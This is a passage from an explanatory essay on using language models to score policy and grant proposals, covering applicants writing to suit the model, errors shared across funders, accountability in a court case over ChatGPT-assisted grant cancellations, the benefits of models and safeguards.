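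If a model's scores are right more often than an official's judgment, the official will do better on average by following them. Overruling a correct score is an error, just as following a wrong one is, so the official needs to know which kinds of proposal the model tends to misjudge. A city that has tested its model on old bus budgets might trust it to add up the parking income, but not to forecast how many drivers will stop coming.

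### Writing for the model

Applicants who know that a model will score their proposals can first ask the same model, or a similar one, to score their drafts, and keep revising until the score rises. RAND's cycle of criticism and revision is similar, but uses invented stakeholders instead of a funder's criteria.

An applicant can raise a proposal's score without improving the plan. Suppose a model's scores for different wordings of the same bus proposal have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, because the model consistently scores some phrasings higher than others. If the drafters write ten versions with the same buses, costs and parking charges, and submit the one that scores highest, it will on average score about 0.8 points above a typical version.

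The best evidence that applicants could sway a language model through wording comes from tests of style bias, in which confident wording alone got some scientific papers accepted. Those papers were rewritten by researchers, not by applicants seeking money, so the tests show that rewording can work but not how often applicants would do it. If drafters learn to remove their hedging, a council will read forecasts that sound more certain than they are.

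People already write for their reviewers, and a funder that publishes its criteria wants them to. If a rubric gives points for naming a source of income, drafters who want those points have to find one, which improves the proposal. Writing for reviewers is mainly a problem when they reward features that are easy to add, such as headings and confident phrases. Funders can limit this problem by scoring facts that are hard to fake, such as a signed agreement with a bus company.

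Keeping the model secret is a weaker defence, because models tend to share preferences and applicants can guess. Secrecy would also make it harder for rejected applicants to challenge the result.

### The same mistake at many funders

A good proposal that one funder wrongly rejects can usually go to another. This works because different reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose five funders each wrongly reject 20% of good proposals. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five reject a given one is:

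0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032

Suppose five funders each wrongly reject 20% of good proposals. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five reject a given good proposal is 0.032%, or about 3 in 10,000. If all five use the same model in the same way and make identical errors, the chance is 20%, or 2,000 in 10,000. Each funder rejects as many good proposals as before, but all five now reject the same ones, so those applicants can't get funding from any of them.

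Real funders' errors would be partly shared, which is enough to greatly increase the number of good proposals that all five reject. Suppose half of each funder's mistakes come from a shared dislike that affects 10% of good proposals, and the rest are independent. All five will then reject the same 10% or so of good proposals, over 300 times as many as if their errors were fully independent.

A more accurate model wouldn't remove this problem. If the shared model wrongly rejected only 5% of good proposals, an applicant who could apply to only one funder would be better off than with a human reviewer who rejects 20%. But an applicant who could apply to all five would be worse off, with a 5% chance of failing everywhere instead of 0.032% with five independent human reviewers. The unusual ideas that most need a second opinion are probably also the ones a model is most likely to misjudge.

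There is no direct evidence here that several funders have rejected the same good proposal because of a model, but some of the conditions for it exist. In the homelessness test, models usually chose the same policy. Models that scored Swedish fellowship applications agreed with one another more than with the experts, which suggests that they share some mistakes. Buying models from different companies should therefore help, but not as much as using five independent reviewers would.

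Governments may also end up with fewer kinds of tool. The British government built Redbox to summarise documents and draft briefings, and 5,330 officials used it at its peak. The government stopped developing it after large technology companies began to offer similar tools, such as Microsoft Copilot, often as part of existing software contracts. Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* reports that the technology department also closed Parlex, a tool for searching parliamentary debates. A commercial product may be better than the tool it replaces, but departments that buy the same one are more likely to make the same errors.

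Human reviewers' errors aren't independent either, because they read the same journals, went to similar universities and may share a popular belief about free buses. The 0.032% figure is therefore too optimistic for human funders, and models are worse in this respect only if they share more errors than people do. Funders can also make their decisions less alike by using their own criteria and having a person read a random sample of the rejected proposals.

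### Who answers for the decision

When a model contributes to a decision, several people can each believe that someone else is responsible for it. The official who signs a rejection may be relying on the model's score. The analyst who ran the model may think the official made the decision, and the company that sells the model will point out that neither had to follow the score.

In the humanities case, the termination letters carried McDonald's name, but DOGE staff wrote and sent them and typed his signature. McDonald didn't know that anyone had used ChatGPT and didn't consider AI an appropriate tool for the task. He could see that some of the reasons were bad, and he asked Fox to spare grants where the explanation showed no connection to DEI, while acknowledging that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh, who had the real power over the outcome but hadn't read the applications, refused.

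The government then argued in court that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. She saw "no distinction to be drawn here between the Government and ChatGPT", and compared the government to lawyers who blame ChatGPT for made-up cases in their court filings.

The ruling is good evidence that using a model doesn't have to weaken legal responsibility, at least when officials choose the tool and adopt its reasons. But it took a year of litigation. Two professors among the grantees said their grants had required them to take leave from their jobs, so they depended on money the government then cancelled. A resident who loses a bus route because of a model's score is unlikely to sue.

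Responsibility for a policy can also be unclear when no model is involved. A policy may pass through a dozen committees before it fails, and the minister has usually left the post by then. A model could even make responsibility clearer if the agency keeps the prompt and the answers, because they show exactly what someone asked for. Fox's short question, for example, became some of the strongest evidence against the government.

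### The case for using models

Without a model, people often judge policy proposals in a hurry. Gilbert (2026), in *How AI can transform policymaking*, recalls seeing four men from the same school, on more than one occasion, make policy overnight in Downing Street over pizza and beer for an announcement the next morning. Gilbert argues that policies nearly always fail because nobody asked the questions that would have revealed their flaws. A model can generate such questions at any hour, without the career concerns that can stop people from raising them.

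Gilbert's main example is a British probation reform from 2014 that cost 3.7 billion pounds. The government paid private companies according to whether offenders committed new crimes, but that data took two years to arrive and nobody could attribute it to a particular company. The number of new offences per reoffender rose by 22%, and ending the contracts early cost another 467 million pounds. Using a model to check how officials would measure success under the draft might well have revealed the problem.

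But probation staff objected to the reform, and a parliamentary committee warned in 2016 that the payment scheme couldn't work. Ministers who ignored them might have ignored a model too. A model is most useful to officials who want to find the flaws in their plans. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a British charity that works on poverty, similarly warns against assuming that a lack of evidence is the only reason for poor policymaking. It adds that AI has outperformed manual methods in only a small number of narrow uses.

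The evidence for speed is better. If checking Consult's output took ten times as long as it did in the water review, it would take 220 hours, still far less than reading 50,000 responses. Scotland's public health minister, Jenni Minto, said in a UK government press release that the tool let officials move more quickly to the policy questions. The Policy Atlas pilots suggest a limit to these savings. A model can shorten the search for evidence, but officials still need time to decide what the evidence means, and their decisions may be worse if managers cut that time too.

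Models can also apply one standard to every proposal. In the water review, two practised groups of people chose the same themes for only 55% of responses, so the result of a human review depends partly on who reads which response. But a consistent model can make the same mistake every time. ChatGPT's feedback on every humanities grant that Fox gave it included the same vague question, and a more careful reading of each grant would have been better, even if it were less consistent.

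Small organisations may have the most to gain. The British government estimates that outside analysis of one consultation can cost up to 100,000 pounds, more than a neighbourhood association could pay. Such a group could pay almost nothing to have a model find the weak points in the city's bus proposal, and the chat method that Turobov and Coyle recommend requires no programming. This benefit is plausible but unmeasured. Large lobby groups can use the same models and have more staff to check and improve the results, so the gap between them and small groups might not shrink.

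### Safeguards

The most common safeguard is to have a person check the model's output. The humanities case shows that this fails if the person doesn't read the underlying material or can't change the decision. Reviewers need the time and authority to do both, and they should read the proposal before seeing the score. For the bus proposal, the city could have an official write down a provisional verdict before reading the model's, then explain any change.

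A second safeguard is to compare a tool's results with those of human reviewers before relying on it. Consult has the strongest evidence of this kind, because its developers published scores from two live consultations and the Water Commission tested the tool on a sample of responses for its own review. These tests measure how often the tool matches human reviewers, but not whether later checks catch the remaining errors or whether the resulting policies are better.

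Turobov and Coyle required the model to attach a quotation to every label. An official who reads that the bus proposal "ignores disabled passengers" can check this against the quoted passage. The researchers used the quotations to check the model's work and found that it sometimes produced spurious output, so the rule has some practical support. The quotations can't reveal points the model missed, because a missing label has no quotation.

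They also advise departments to write down a protocol for each analysis, have a senior official approve the method, and decide whether documents may be sent outside the department. That decision affects which tools a department can use, because both of their GPT methods sent documents to an outside company. A department with confidential bids might need to run a model on its own computers, even if it is weaker. This advice is sensible, but they didn't test whether following it reduces mistakes.

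Another approach is to limit what the model decides. Solaun Boada separates checking formal eligibility, such as deadlines and missing forms, from interpreting rules and judging merit. Errors in formal checks are easy to prove, so an applicant can appeal with a receipt or a date. A low merit score is harder to appeal because the applicant has no such definite evidence. A city could therefore let a model return a bus proposal that lacks a budget, but leave it to the council to reject one whose budget is unconvincing.

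None of this helps outsiders if the agency hides its use of a model. The government first gave the court 27 documents about the humanities grants, and none of them mentioned AI. The prompts and ChatGPT's answers came out only after McMahon ordered a fuller search, which produced about 3,700 more documents. An agency that uses a model to judge proposals should keep the model's name, the prompt, the full answer and the official's own reasons in one file, and give rejected applicants a copy.
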